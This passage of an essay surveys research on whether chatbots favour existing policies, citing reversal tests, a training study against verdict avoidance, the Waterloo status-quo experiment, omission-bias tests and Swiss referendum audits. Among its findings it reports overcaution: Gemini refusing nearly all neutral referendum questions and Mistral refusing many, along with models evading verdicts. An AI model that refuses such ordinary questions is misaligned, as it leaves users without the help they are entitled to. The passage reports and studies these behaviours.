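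*Justice After Identity* summarises several critics of impartiality, who doubt that treating both sides alike is always fair. Iris Marion Young argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its standpoint as universal. Charles Mills argued that a theory that starts by assuming citizens are free and equal may misdescribe institutions that grew out of conquest and slavery. Suppose a family's land came from conquest. In a debate about whether parents may leave their property to their children, both sides assume that the parents rightfully own it. An answer could give both sides equal space and still miss the main objection, which is that the land was not theirs to leave.

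Rawls's argument also gives uncertain support to balance. He argued that people behind the veil would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. People who reasoned his way might prefer a chatbot that spoke up for the poor to one that both camps liked equally. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but concluded that people should maximise average welfare, so not knowing one's own position rules out self-serving choices without settling what to choose.

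A stronger reply to the critics is that balance can weaken support for an arrangement by exposing people to criticism they would not otherwise meet. If nine people in ten take inheritance for granted, an answer that spends half its length on the case against inheritance gives that case far more attention than everyday conversation does. The criticism will be new to more of its readers than the defence will. Phan and colleagues list "false balance" as a form of bias because it gives a fringe view the same standing as a consensus.

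Some evidence suggests that training helps models present several views in one answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compared models' answers before and after training, and found that base models spread information across many answers, while trained models tended to gather it into a single longer one. Someone who asks a chatbot about inheritance only once may therefore see more arguments than a base model would have given them.

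*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user revealed a belief. People who say they support the present law may therefore be the least likely to read the case against it. A balanced answer can also leave out some criticisms entirely. If a chatbot compares only a 20 per cent inheritance tax with a 30 per cent one, the reader learns nothing about abolishing inheritance itself.

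### Telling bias from caution

If a chatbot is more sceptical of change than of existing law, it may be biased or it may have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can help show which.

Suppose a country taxes large estates at 20 per cent. When one user asks a chatbot about raising the rate to 25 per cent, it warns that rich families may save less or move abroad. When another asks about cutting the rate to 15 per cent, the chatbot warns of lost revenue and wider inequality. Each warning is sensible, but together they suggest that 20 per cent is better than the rates on either side. Bostrom and Ord argue that only a few possible values of such a quantity can be better than their neighbours, so it would be surprising if the current value happened to be one of them, and anyone who thinks it is should explain why.

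The need to balance opportunity against family explains why the best rate might lie between 0% and 100%, but not why it should be today's rate.

Transition costs, such as the disruption of family plans, are a better reason to keep an existing arrangement. Bostrom and Ord give the example of American units of measurement. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but switching might do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate such costs, because a society bears them once while the benefits of a good change continue.

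Risk can also justify caution, but only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. Unforeseen effects may be good as well as bad, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution.

Defenders of an old institution may also argue that it has survived long testing. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about biology. Evolution may have brought the size of the human heart close to its best value, but only if conditions have stayed the same and what helped our ancestors reproduce is also good for us now. A law that governments have adjusted for a century may likewise contain lessons that no single reformer could work out. But conditions may have changed, and the law may have lasted because it suited influential families. A chatbot that cites an institution's long survival in its defence should have some reason to think that the pressures on that institution favoured the public.

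Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test to weigh these reasons together. Suppose a court ruling opens a loophole that lets a fifth of the value of large estates escape the 20 per cent tax, so estates pay only 16 per cent overall. The government raises the official rate to 25 per cent, which brings the overall rate back to 20. Years later the loophole is about to close, and estates will pay the full 25 per cent unless the government acts. Should it cut the official rate back to 20?

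Someone who says yes has passed the test, because they want 20 per cent even when keeping it takes a new law. Someone who says no is content with 25 per cent, so they have a strong reason to support that rate today, when there is no loophole. Concern about disruption doesn't obviously justify treating the two cases differently, since families would face a higher bill in both. A chatbot that advised against the rise today and against the cut later would favour whatever happens when nobody acts.

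These tests suit quantities that can go up or down, such as tax rates and prison terms, better than changes whose opposite is less clear, such as abolishing a monarchy. Bostrom and Ord note that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy, possibly because people have more practice in thinking about changes to it and so are less biased. The tests also require judgements to compare. If a chatbot never gives a verdict, researchers have to look at which options it warns about and how strongly, or swap which policy is described as old and which as new.

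### Substance and evasion

Many people who complain about balanced answers are objecting to evasion. Phan and colleagues try to train a model not to be evasive, and they warn against "verdict avoidance", where a long answer lists facts about both sides but deliberately avoids any evaluation.

They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B about 500 prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a disputed topic. A second model gave each answer one score for political slant and another for whether it reached a real conclusion. The reward was the product of two numbers based on these scores:

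| | No evaluation | Empty conclusion | Genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between left and right | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

An answer that treats the sides evenly but ends by saying that "the debate continues" earns 4 points. A somewhat slanted answer with a genuine conclusion earns 6. The best answer is even-handed and still makes a judgement, which can be a qualified one:

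> Light taxes on modest bequests are easy to defend because families depend on the money, but the case for leaving the largest fortunes untaxed is much weaker.

Phan and colleagues also trained the model on another 500 prompts about how good or bad something was, rewarding it for answering directly. They then tested it on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, by asking it to praise or criticise each one. Its score for treating the two sides alike rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. So training can make a model both more even-handed and more willing to take a position.

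Simply telling a model to be even-handed did not achieve this. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score for treating the sides alike from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. Part of that fall comes from the study's definition of helpfulness, which penalises a model for adding the other side when a user asks for only one.

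Phan and colleagues' reward system also penalises some answers that aren't evasive. An answer might give the strongest arguments about inheritance, explain exactly where they conflict, and leave the judgement to the reader. Because it lacks a conclusion, it would lose most of the reward, even if readers learned more from it than from a short verdict.

The OvertonScore, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed, doesn't require a verdict. It takes its name from the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate, and measures how much of that range an answer includes:

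coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. To find the viewpoints, the researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write their own opinions and vote on one another's, then grouped people who voted alike. A viewpoint counts as represented if the people who hold it rate the answer, on average, at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective.

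On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though about two-thirds of participants held one of those two views. The eight models in the study averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over 60 questions. Even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as represented if any of the eight models represented it, the score was only 0.687.

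Models often leave out views that people hold, and this could go unnoticed as a slant. On the questions that the study shared with the 2025 survey of perceived slant by Sean Westwood and colleagues, models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more partisan to readers, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and slant scores. That figure comes from only seven models, so it could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views. A company that tried only to avoid seeming slanted might end up with narrower answers.

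Stray and colleagues point out that adding viewpoints also makes an answer longer and harder to read, and that including one group's view may lower another group's approval. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to cover many perspectives did so better than models that were only prompted to.

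Even a perfect OvertonScore would not rule out a bias towards existing arrangements. If none of the 1,208 Americans wants to abolish inheritance, a model can ignore the idea without lowering its score. Researchers could ask people in countries with different laws to supply the viewpoints, then check whether a model leaves out the foreign ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly suggests letting the set of viewpoints vary with the group that supplies it.

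### What should a correction aim for?

A developer that finds its chatbot favours the status quo too much could train it to include more radical positions, question existing laws harder and mention structural causes more often. This might make its answers about inheritance fairer, but it could also make the chatbot treat the ban on child labour as an open question. Some arrangements deserve their good reputation, and a chatbot that made them look doubtful would mislead its users.

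The developer therefore needs some view of which arrangements deserve criticism. *Justice After Identity* argues that a charge of bias presupposes a standard, such as equal treatment, need or the repair of past wrongs, and people disagree about which to use. Human approval can't settle that disagreement, because a model trained on it is "aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice". The people who approve may have adapted to an unjust arrangement.

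Phan and colleagues use the midpoint between left and right as their standard. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a covertly left-wing and a covertly right-wing answer on each topic, and rewarded Qwen for landing between the two. If Gemini's version of either side is inaccurate, the midpoint will be too. They kept only topics that clearly divide left and right in American or Western politics, so the training doesn't directly cover arrangements that both sides accept. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would agree on. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before it recommends a policy. Its members would have more time to think than most voters, but they too would have grown up under the present laws.

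Zajko wants developers to say openly what kind of society their models should promote, and mentions justice and substantive equality as possible goals. This would make the standard easier to criticise. It would also reduce the trust across political camps that Stray and colleagues want to protect, since many users would reject the goal.

The developer could aim more modestly for the chatbot to judge inheritance the same way whether or not it is the law. The chatbot could then defend inheritance in both countries or criticise it in both, and consistency gives no reason to prefer either. Its answers about the two countries should still differ somewhat, because abolishing an old system has drawbacks that declining to introduce it does not. To decide how large a difference those drawbacks justify, the developer would have to judge how much the present arrangement is worth keeping.

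## Do models favour a policy because it already exists?

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for status quo bias by presenting the same plans as new and as already in place. In their study, published in *Environmental Research Communications* in October 2026, chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about twice as often when it already existed as when it was new.

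### The same plan, new or already in place

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of questions from the study. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against the pause. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advises keeping it.

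The researchers built 24 scenarios like this one by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality), three roles for the user and two ways of phrasing the question. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent in steps of one, and wrote each version twice, once with the plan as new and once with it already in place. Each of the six chatbots therefore answered 4,800 prompts. A separate language model classified the 28,800 answers as advice to proceed, advice to backtrack or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

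The chatbots advised proceeding about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent of the time when it was new. So in at least 36 of every 100 matched pairs, a chatbot advised keeping a plan that it did not advise starting.

Suppose a chatbot accepted any plan that gave up no more than a fixed share of the emissions savings. To match the averages, its limit would have to be 34 per cent for new plans and 70 per cent for existing ones. Real answers were less consistent than this, and one chatbot rejected the new turbine pause even though it gave up only 1 per cent of the savings.

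The chatbots behaved similarly, with only 6.2 per cent of the variation in answers due to which chatbot was answering. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. The cause of the gap is probably something the models share, but they have a lot in common, including much of their training text and some form of approval-based training.

### Why is the odds ratio 7.5?

The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans than for new ones. Odds are the chance of getting an answer divided by the chance of not getting it. They are 70/30, or about 2.3, for existing plans and 34/66, or about 0.5, for new ones. The ratio between them is about 4.5, well below the reported 7.5.

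The two odds ratios most likely differ because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases before calculating theirs. The usual method for yes-or-no data is logistic regression, which can estimate the effect of a plan's existence while holding the scenario, the trade-off and the chatbot constant. It normally gives a larger odds ratio than the overall rates do, and neither number is a mistake. The figure of 6.2 per cent for differences between chatbots suggests that the researchers used an analysis of this kind.

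These invented figures show how the two can differ. Half the dilemmas are easy, because the plan costs little, and half are hard:

| | Proceed if the plan is new | Proceed if it exists | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dilemmas | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Hard dilemmas | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| All dilemmas together | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

In both kinds of dilemma, the plan's existence multiplies the odds by 7.5. Combining the two kinds pulls the overall rates towards the middle, where the odds are closer together, so the odds ratio falls to 4.5.

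Chatbots were about twice as likely to advise staying the course, at 70 per cent against 34 per cent. Neither ratio means that they were "7.5 times more likely" to do so, as *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) claims, since 7.5 times 34 per cent would be 255 per cent.

### Cars, recipes and heating

The policy dilemmas were part of a larger study, with 7,548 queries and 54,888 prompts across 11 models. The other queries were requests for everyday advice about cars, recipes and home heating, and the results for those were much weaker.

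When users asked for recipes, 40 per cent of the suggestions were vegetarian or vegan, and when they asked about heating, 21 per cent were heat pumps. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in either. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often an unbiased adviser would recommend a heat pump. That depends on the house, the climate and the price of electricity. Only the policy dilemmas were designed to vary the framing alone.

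Chatbots' car recommendations are tentative evidence of status quo bias. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to an imaginary user whose old car was electric. But this may also be good advice, since someone who has owned an electric car probably has somewhere to charge it and knows whether they like driving one.

According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most people already buy them, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. Wynes interprets this as advice lagging behind the market. This may be because the models learned from text written when fewer people drove electric cars. If so, the chatbots would be defending a status quo that no longer exists, and models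 trained on newer text would catch up.

The study found a clear effect in one of its four areas, possibly because the questions differed. The policy dilemmas explicitly include an existing plan, while someone asking what to cook for dinner usually has no plan yet. If that is the reason, chatbots might show the bias mainly when a user describes the present arrangement and asks whether to change it, as people often do when asking about laws.

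### Other explanations for the gap

A chatbot may have been agreeing with the user rather than defending the policy. The University of Waterloo says the chatbots reinforced decisions that the user had already made. A staffer whose government runs the turbine pause might well seem to support it. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which tested models' views on the environment, found that their answers shifted towards whatever ideology the user stated.

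But in the second version the staffer asks whether to repeal the pause, which suggests doubts about it. A chatbot that tended to agree with the user would lean somewhat towards repeal in that version and towards the new pause in the first, but the answers encouraged neither. Researchers could separate the two explanations by stating in the prompt who introduced the policy. If chatbots favoured keeping the policy just as readily when the staffer's opponents had introduced it the year before, agreement with the user would explain little of the gap.

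Some of the gap may also be justified, because change can be disruptive and an existing policy has a record to examine, even if the prompt gives the same cost for both versions. Wynes accepts that it "might be very good for AI to favour the status quo" in areas such as proven medical advice.

These reasons are stronger for some policies than for others. Repealing a pension scheme would upset plans that people made decades ago, but ending a seasonal pause for turbines would disrupt very little. If these reasons explained the gap, it would be large for policies that are disruptive to reverse and small for the rest. The published averages don't show whether it was, or how much of a 36-point gap would also appear in a careful adviser's answers.

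People show the same tendency. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, describes an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample. Participants read about a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those told it was planned rated it lower than those told it was already in place. This difference was larger than the one associated with being a cyclist or a regular driver. So chatbots could have picked up the bias from human writing or from raters who share it. The Waterloo study can't distinguish these explanations because it tested only finished chatbots.

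On average, the chatbots seemed much more willing to defend a protection once somebody had introduced it. This doesn't look like conservatism in the party sense. The plans in the dilemmas included animal protections and equality measures, which left-wing parties often support, and consumer freedoms, which right-wing parties often support. A conservative chatbot would have resisted some of these plans whether or not they were already in place.

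For the same reason, the bias need not harm the climate. In the turbine example, advising against a new pause protects the emissions savings, while advising the government to keep an old pause gives some of them up. Wynes is concerned that a chatbot that favoured existing arrangements in general would slow the move away from fossil fuels, because the present economy depends heavily on them. In a country that had already made that move, the same chatbot would help to protect it.

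### A preference for doing nothing

Keeping a policy usually means doing nothing, so the Waterloo chatbots may have favoured inaction rather than existing policies as such. A related tendency, omission bias, is to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *OMIT the Action*, using pairs of dilemmas in which doing nothing leads to opposite results.

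In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying badly injured on the road. A friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to ask for this. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to intervene.

A model whose answers consistently favour killing the deer should answer yes and then no, while one whose answers consistently oppose it should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so those answers favour inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two yeses as action bias.

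They started with 680 dilemmas from an earlier collection and used a language model to rewrite them in pairs. They then had a model answer each pair from five philosophical positions, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two positions consistently supported opposite outcomes. Eight models then answered these pairs with no philosophical instructions:

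| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model answering at random would choose inaction both times in 25 per cent of pairs and action both times in another 25 per cent, so the difference between the first two columns matters more than the first column alone. Seven of the eight models leaned towards inaction, and Gemini leaned towards action.

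The rates come from unusually hard cases. Omission bias averaged about 30 per cent on the chosen pairs, but about 12 per cent on a random sample of the pairs that Lee and colleagues discarded. Even the discarded pairs came from dilemmas without a clear right answer, so the study can't show how models behave when the right choice is obvious. Political questions that call for a balanced answer are probably more like the chosen pairs.

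Within each of the three families where Lee and colleagues could compare sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. They warn against generalising from this, because the models' training may also have differed. All eight models they tested are weaker than the best current chatbots, which may therefore show even less of this bias. But the Waterloo researchers found that newer models favoured existing policies as much as older ones did. Perhaps a preference for existing policies is a separate bias that doesn't decrease in the same way, though the two studies used such different questions that the comparison is rough.

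Some of the apparent omission bias may just be a habit of answering no. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an earlier study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, which found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. For example, the models were more likely than people to recommend leaving the law alone when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. They also tended to answer "no" when a logically equivalent question required "yes" for the same choice. In the deer example, "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model with this habit would appear to prefer inaction. The same habit would produce the two answers about the turbines, where the staffer asks first whether to introduce the pause and then whether to repeal it. Asking half the time whether to *keep* the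 pause would show how much the wording affects the answers.

Asking chatbots about a policy with an expiry date would distinguish a preference for existing policies from a preference for inaction. If the turbine pause were due to end in December unless the government renewed it, a chatbot that favours existing policies should recommend renewal, while one that favours inaction should recommend letting the pause lapse. Asking the same question about an inheritance tax would show which preference matters for the claim about the social order. A chatbot that only favoured inaction would recommend keeping most laws but letting a temporary rent freeze or welfare programme expire.

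### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Lee and colleagues tried four instructions for reducing omission bias, and two helped on average. One was to reason step by step before answering, and the other was to state the relevant moral principle in a sentence and then apply it. With these instructions, models more often chose the same outcome in both versions, though they also more often chose to act in both.

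The other two made omission bias worse on average. In one, the model was told to give a tentative answer, then arguments against it, and then a final answer. In the other, it was told to imagine the same dilemma with the default reversed, much as in Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which settles on inaction early may use any further reasoning to defend it. So researchers can use the reversal test to help detect a model's bias, but telling the model to apply a similar test to its own answer may not remove that bias.

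*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for four judgement biases: status quo bias, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate), neglect of base rates and the sunk cost fallacy. Cues meant to trigger a bias moved the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, and prompts meant to reduce the biases made them slightly worse. The averages combine all four biases, so they don't show how much of the shift came from a preference for the status quo.

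Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to argue for doing something new. This would at least show them arguments that the chatbot might leave out if they simply asked for advice. They would have to weigh those arguments themselves, because a chatbot that argues for change on request may still recommend the existing policy when asked for its verdict.

### Modest solutions from earlier chatbots

Complaints that chatbots favour the status quo on the environment go back to much older models. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues studied four early chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers separately asked each chatbot 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, such as deforestation and water scarcity. They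 looked for signs of bias in the 1,512 answers and counted how often certain words appeared.

The chatbots mostly proposed modest measures. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven lists wider use of sustainable technology and more public education among their usual suggestions. The chatbots avoided proposals to rethink endless economic growth or dismantle colonialism, and almost never used the term "environmental justice". Each company's newer chatbot was as biased as its older one.

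This resembles the narrow balanced answer about inheritance that compares a 20 per cent tax with a 30 per cent one and leaves out abolition. A reader who sees only modest proposals may conclude that nothing larger is possible, and an answer that makes an arrangement seem harder to change could be system-justifying.

But van der Ven and colleagues didn't vary which policy was already in place. They judged the answers against their own view of what the problems require, and someone who thought better technology would be enough might find the same answers sound. The chatbots might also recommend technology and education in a country that had already stopped pursuing economic growth, where that advice would challenge the status quo. The study therefore shows that the chatbots favour moderate measures, but not that they favour a policy because it already exists.

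The chatbots' answers about who is to blame for environmental problems were also mixed. They named governments far more often than businesses, and rarely mentioned investors. Such answers protect companies from criticism but expose the state to it, so they defend only part of the social order.

### Keeping a policy without calling it fair

None of these studies measured whether a chatbot presents the existing arrangement as fair or legitimate. The Waterloo researchers recorded whether an answer advised going ahead, and Lee and colleagues recorded a yes or a no. Suppose a minister asks whether to keep a light tax on inheritance. One chatbot might answer:

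> Keep it. Parents have a right to provide for their children, and the present rate is a fair compromise.

Another might give the same advice for a quite different reason:

> Keep it for now. The tax is hard to defend, but you don't have the votes to change it, and a failed attempt would set reform back by years.

The Waterloo method would count both answers as advice to proceed, but only the first justifies the tax. If most of the 70 per cent were like the second, chatbots would be cautious about change without making society look any fairer.

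The town-planning experiment comes closer to measuring legitimacy, because participants evaluated the layout itself rather than only saying whether to build it. Even so, they may have rated a planned layout lower because they dreaded the building work. To test fairness, researchers would have to ask participants about it directly, for example whether the layout treats drivers and cyclists fairly.

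Researchers could start with the answers that chatbots have already given to the turbine question. Judges who didn't know the study's purpose could mark whether each answer calls the pause fair, reasonable or settled. The researchers would then need to compare only answers that give the same advice, because a chatbot that recommends keeping a policy will naturally say more in its favour than one that recommends against starting it. Comparing all the answers would mostly measure the advice again. If chatbots that advised going ahead in both versions called the pause fairer when it was already law, this would be evidence of system-justifying output.

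Researchers could also ask models to explain the pause instead of giving advice about it. If the pause then looked more or less fair as law than as a proposal, a reluctance to recommend change could not be the reason.

A pause for migrating birds is also a minor policy, whereas system justification theory is about arrangements that people's place in society depends on, such as class, property and the relations between men and women. Chatbots that defend a minor regulation may still criticise the distribution of wealth, as the eight models did when Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked whether political and economic systems are fair. Or they may treat large institutions as even more settled than small ones. Invented policies can't show which of these is true, but votes on actual changes to the law, such as Swiss referendums, allow a more realistic test.

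## Does a left-of-centre lean count against the claim?

Most audits place chatbots left of centre, while much of the survey research finds that conservatives are readier to justify the existing system. If a model's political lean shows how attached it is to existing arrangements, these findings count against the claim that approval-based training teaches chatbots to defend the status quo. But a left-leaning model may still resist change. When a researcher put real referendums to eight models that had looked left of centre on a questionnaire, two of them voted against nearly every proposal, whether it favoured the left or the right.

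### Left-leaning models and conservative people

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reviews the earlier audits. David Rozado's studies covered 24 models and 15 tests of political orientation, and found a left lean. In another audit, 96.3 per cent of models fell in the libertarian left quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test. On a voting guide for Germany's 2025 election, models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 per cent of the time. American readers also see most models as leaning towards the Democrats.

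The other half of the objection comes from research on people. Nakagoshi and Inamasu (2023) surveyed 1,428 Japanese voters for *The role of system justification theory in support of the government* and found that those who scored higher on the general and economic system justification scales tended to be more conservative. But conservatives have governed Japan almost continuously since the Second World War, so people who defend the system there are largely defending what conservatives built.

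The link may be different elsewhere. For example, researchers have disagreed about whether the left or the right justifies the system more in Hungary. *The association between system-justifying ideologies and attitudes toward the social market economy* examined two attitudes in Germany that usually go with the right, authoritarianism and a preference for hierarchy between groups. It concluded that their relationship with support for the economic system depends strongly on how the country organises its economy. If that system includes generous welfare, people on the left may defend it more strongly than people on the right.

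Even a solid link between conservatism and system justification would leave many exceptions. If the correlation were 0.5 and both scores were normally distributed, about 28 per cent of people one standard deviation to the left of average would still justify the system more than the average person does. There is also no evidence that the two traits are correlated in language models.

### From a questionnaire to a ballot

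Barmettler, an independent researcher, gave models two Swiss tests. The first was Smartvote, an online questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Models could answer yes (scored as 100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) or no (0).

Barmettler left out eight questions about dividing up a budget and compared the remaining answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. The measure of agreement was

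agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − politician's answer)² / 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" gets 93.75 for agreement with a politician who says yes and 43.75 with one who says no.

All 66 models in the analysis fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), although many agreed most with the Green Liberals. The lean was clear in 9 of 13 policy areas, the exceptions being security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media.

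The second test used 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each one, nine leading models were given a short summary from the official voters' booklet and asked to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of these questions in German, so Barmettler compared only the other eight models' votes with the recommendations of the six main parties.

To compare the two tests, Barmettler ranked the parties from left to right and calculated the correlation between this order and each model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means that it rises. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums.

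A model can have a positive correlation without being right-wing. For example, a model might agree most with the centrist party Die Mitte, then with the centre-right FDP, the Green Liberals, the Greens, the SVP and finally the Social Democrats. Its correlation would be +0.37, although it agrees with the Greens more than with the SVP. The real models also tended to agree most with parties near the centre. Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, while Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

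All eight correlations moved in the same direction. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, this would happen about 0.8 per cent of the time (2 in 256). A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, too small to distinguish from zero with only eight models.

### Two models that nearly always voted no

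A no vote usually leaves Swiss law as it is. When asked in German, Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Barmettler classed 23 as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 per cent. Barmettler calls this pattern aversion to change because neither model clearly favoured one side.

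The other six models showed no such tendency. The table gives the share of yes votes in each of Switzerland's national languages, and how often a model gave the same answer in all of them, leaving out refusals:

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same answer in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
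| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

Half is a reasonable benchmark because Swiss voters approved about half of the proposals. GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times in German and matched every result but one, so voters must have approved either 22 or 24.

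These results count against a general aversion to change. In the University of Waterloo's experiment, chatbots recommended new plans 34 per cent of the time. At that rate a model would have approved about 16 of the 48 referendums, but the six models each approved between 21 and 31. The comparison is rough because the Swiss proposals may have been better than the experiment's new plans. A model that approves half of the proposals could still be biased towards existing law, if it would have approved more had they already been in force.

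Grok's and Mistral's votes don't prove a preference for existing law either. Yes nearly always meant change, so a general tendency to answer no would produce the same result. Mistral voted yes 17 per cent of the time in German but 82 per cent in Romansh. The Romansh figure excludes the 42 per cent of questions it refused to answer, but counting those as no would still give about 48 per cent. A stable preference for existing Swiss law should not depend so much on the language of the question. Grok was steadier, but its yes votes rose from 6 to 25 per cent when it read the full booklet, with arguments for and against.

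Researchers could check by asking Grok whether to repeal the proposals that voters accepted, which are now law. If Grok favours whatever is already law, it should oppose repealing even the measures it voted against.

### Why the models moved to the centre

Barmettler considers three explanations for the shift and favours the one that the referendums involved specific bills with costs. A model may agree that workers deserve better pay but reject a particular law to raise it. Left-wing parties recommend a yes vote more often, so a model that became more reluctant to approve changes would agree with them less without becoming more right-wing.

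This fits Grok and Mistral well but explains less about the other six models, which approved about half of the proposals. Those six must also have approved different proposals from the ones the left supported.

Another possibility is that the models became more moderate because they read arguments from both sides. Barmettler rejects this because the Smartvote prompts contained such arguments and the referendum summaries did not. Longer versions of the booklet also made little difference, and each model kept 81 to 96 per cent of its answers across the three versions.

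The last explanation is the change from four possible answers to two. Barmettler argues that this would lower agreement overall but couldn't reverse the order of the parties, but also acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. A model that would have answered "rather yes" has to choose between a full yes and a no, and it may treat a weak yes as a no. Asking the Smartvote questions again with only two options would show how much the scale matters.

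The models may also have memorised the results. Barmettler accepts that this could explain much of GPT-5.4's 98 per cent match with the voters, but argues that it couldn't explain the shift to the centre, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. That argument is weak, because a model that copied every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. If Die Mitte won more often than the Social Democrats, the model would look centrist even if it hadn't evaluated any of the proposals.

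Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release. Command A matched 80 per cent of the earlier results and 75 per cent of the later ones, while Llama fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so one different answer would move its later figure by 12.5 points. Memory is a less likely explanation for Mistral and Llama, because their answers changed so much with the language.

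Smartvote and the referendums also cover different policies, which makes them harder to compare, and a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a specific proposal rather than an abstract principle. A fairer comparison would present the same policy both as a general aim and as a bill.

### Real motions in three other parliaments

Barmettler expects a similar move to the right wherever models face concrete trade-offs. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions and removed the introductions, which often contained persuasive language. They then had models vote for or against each motion, or abstain in the Spanish case.

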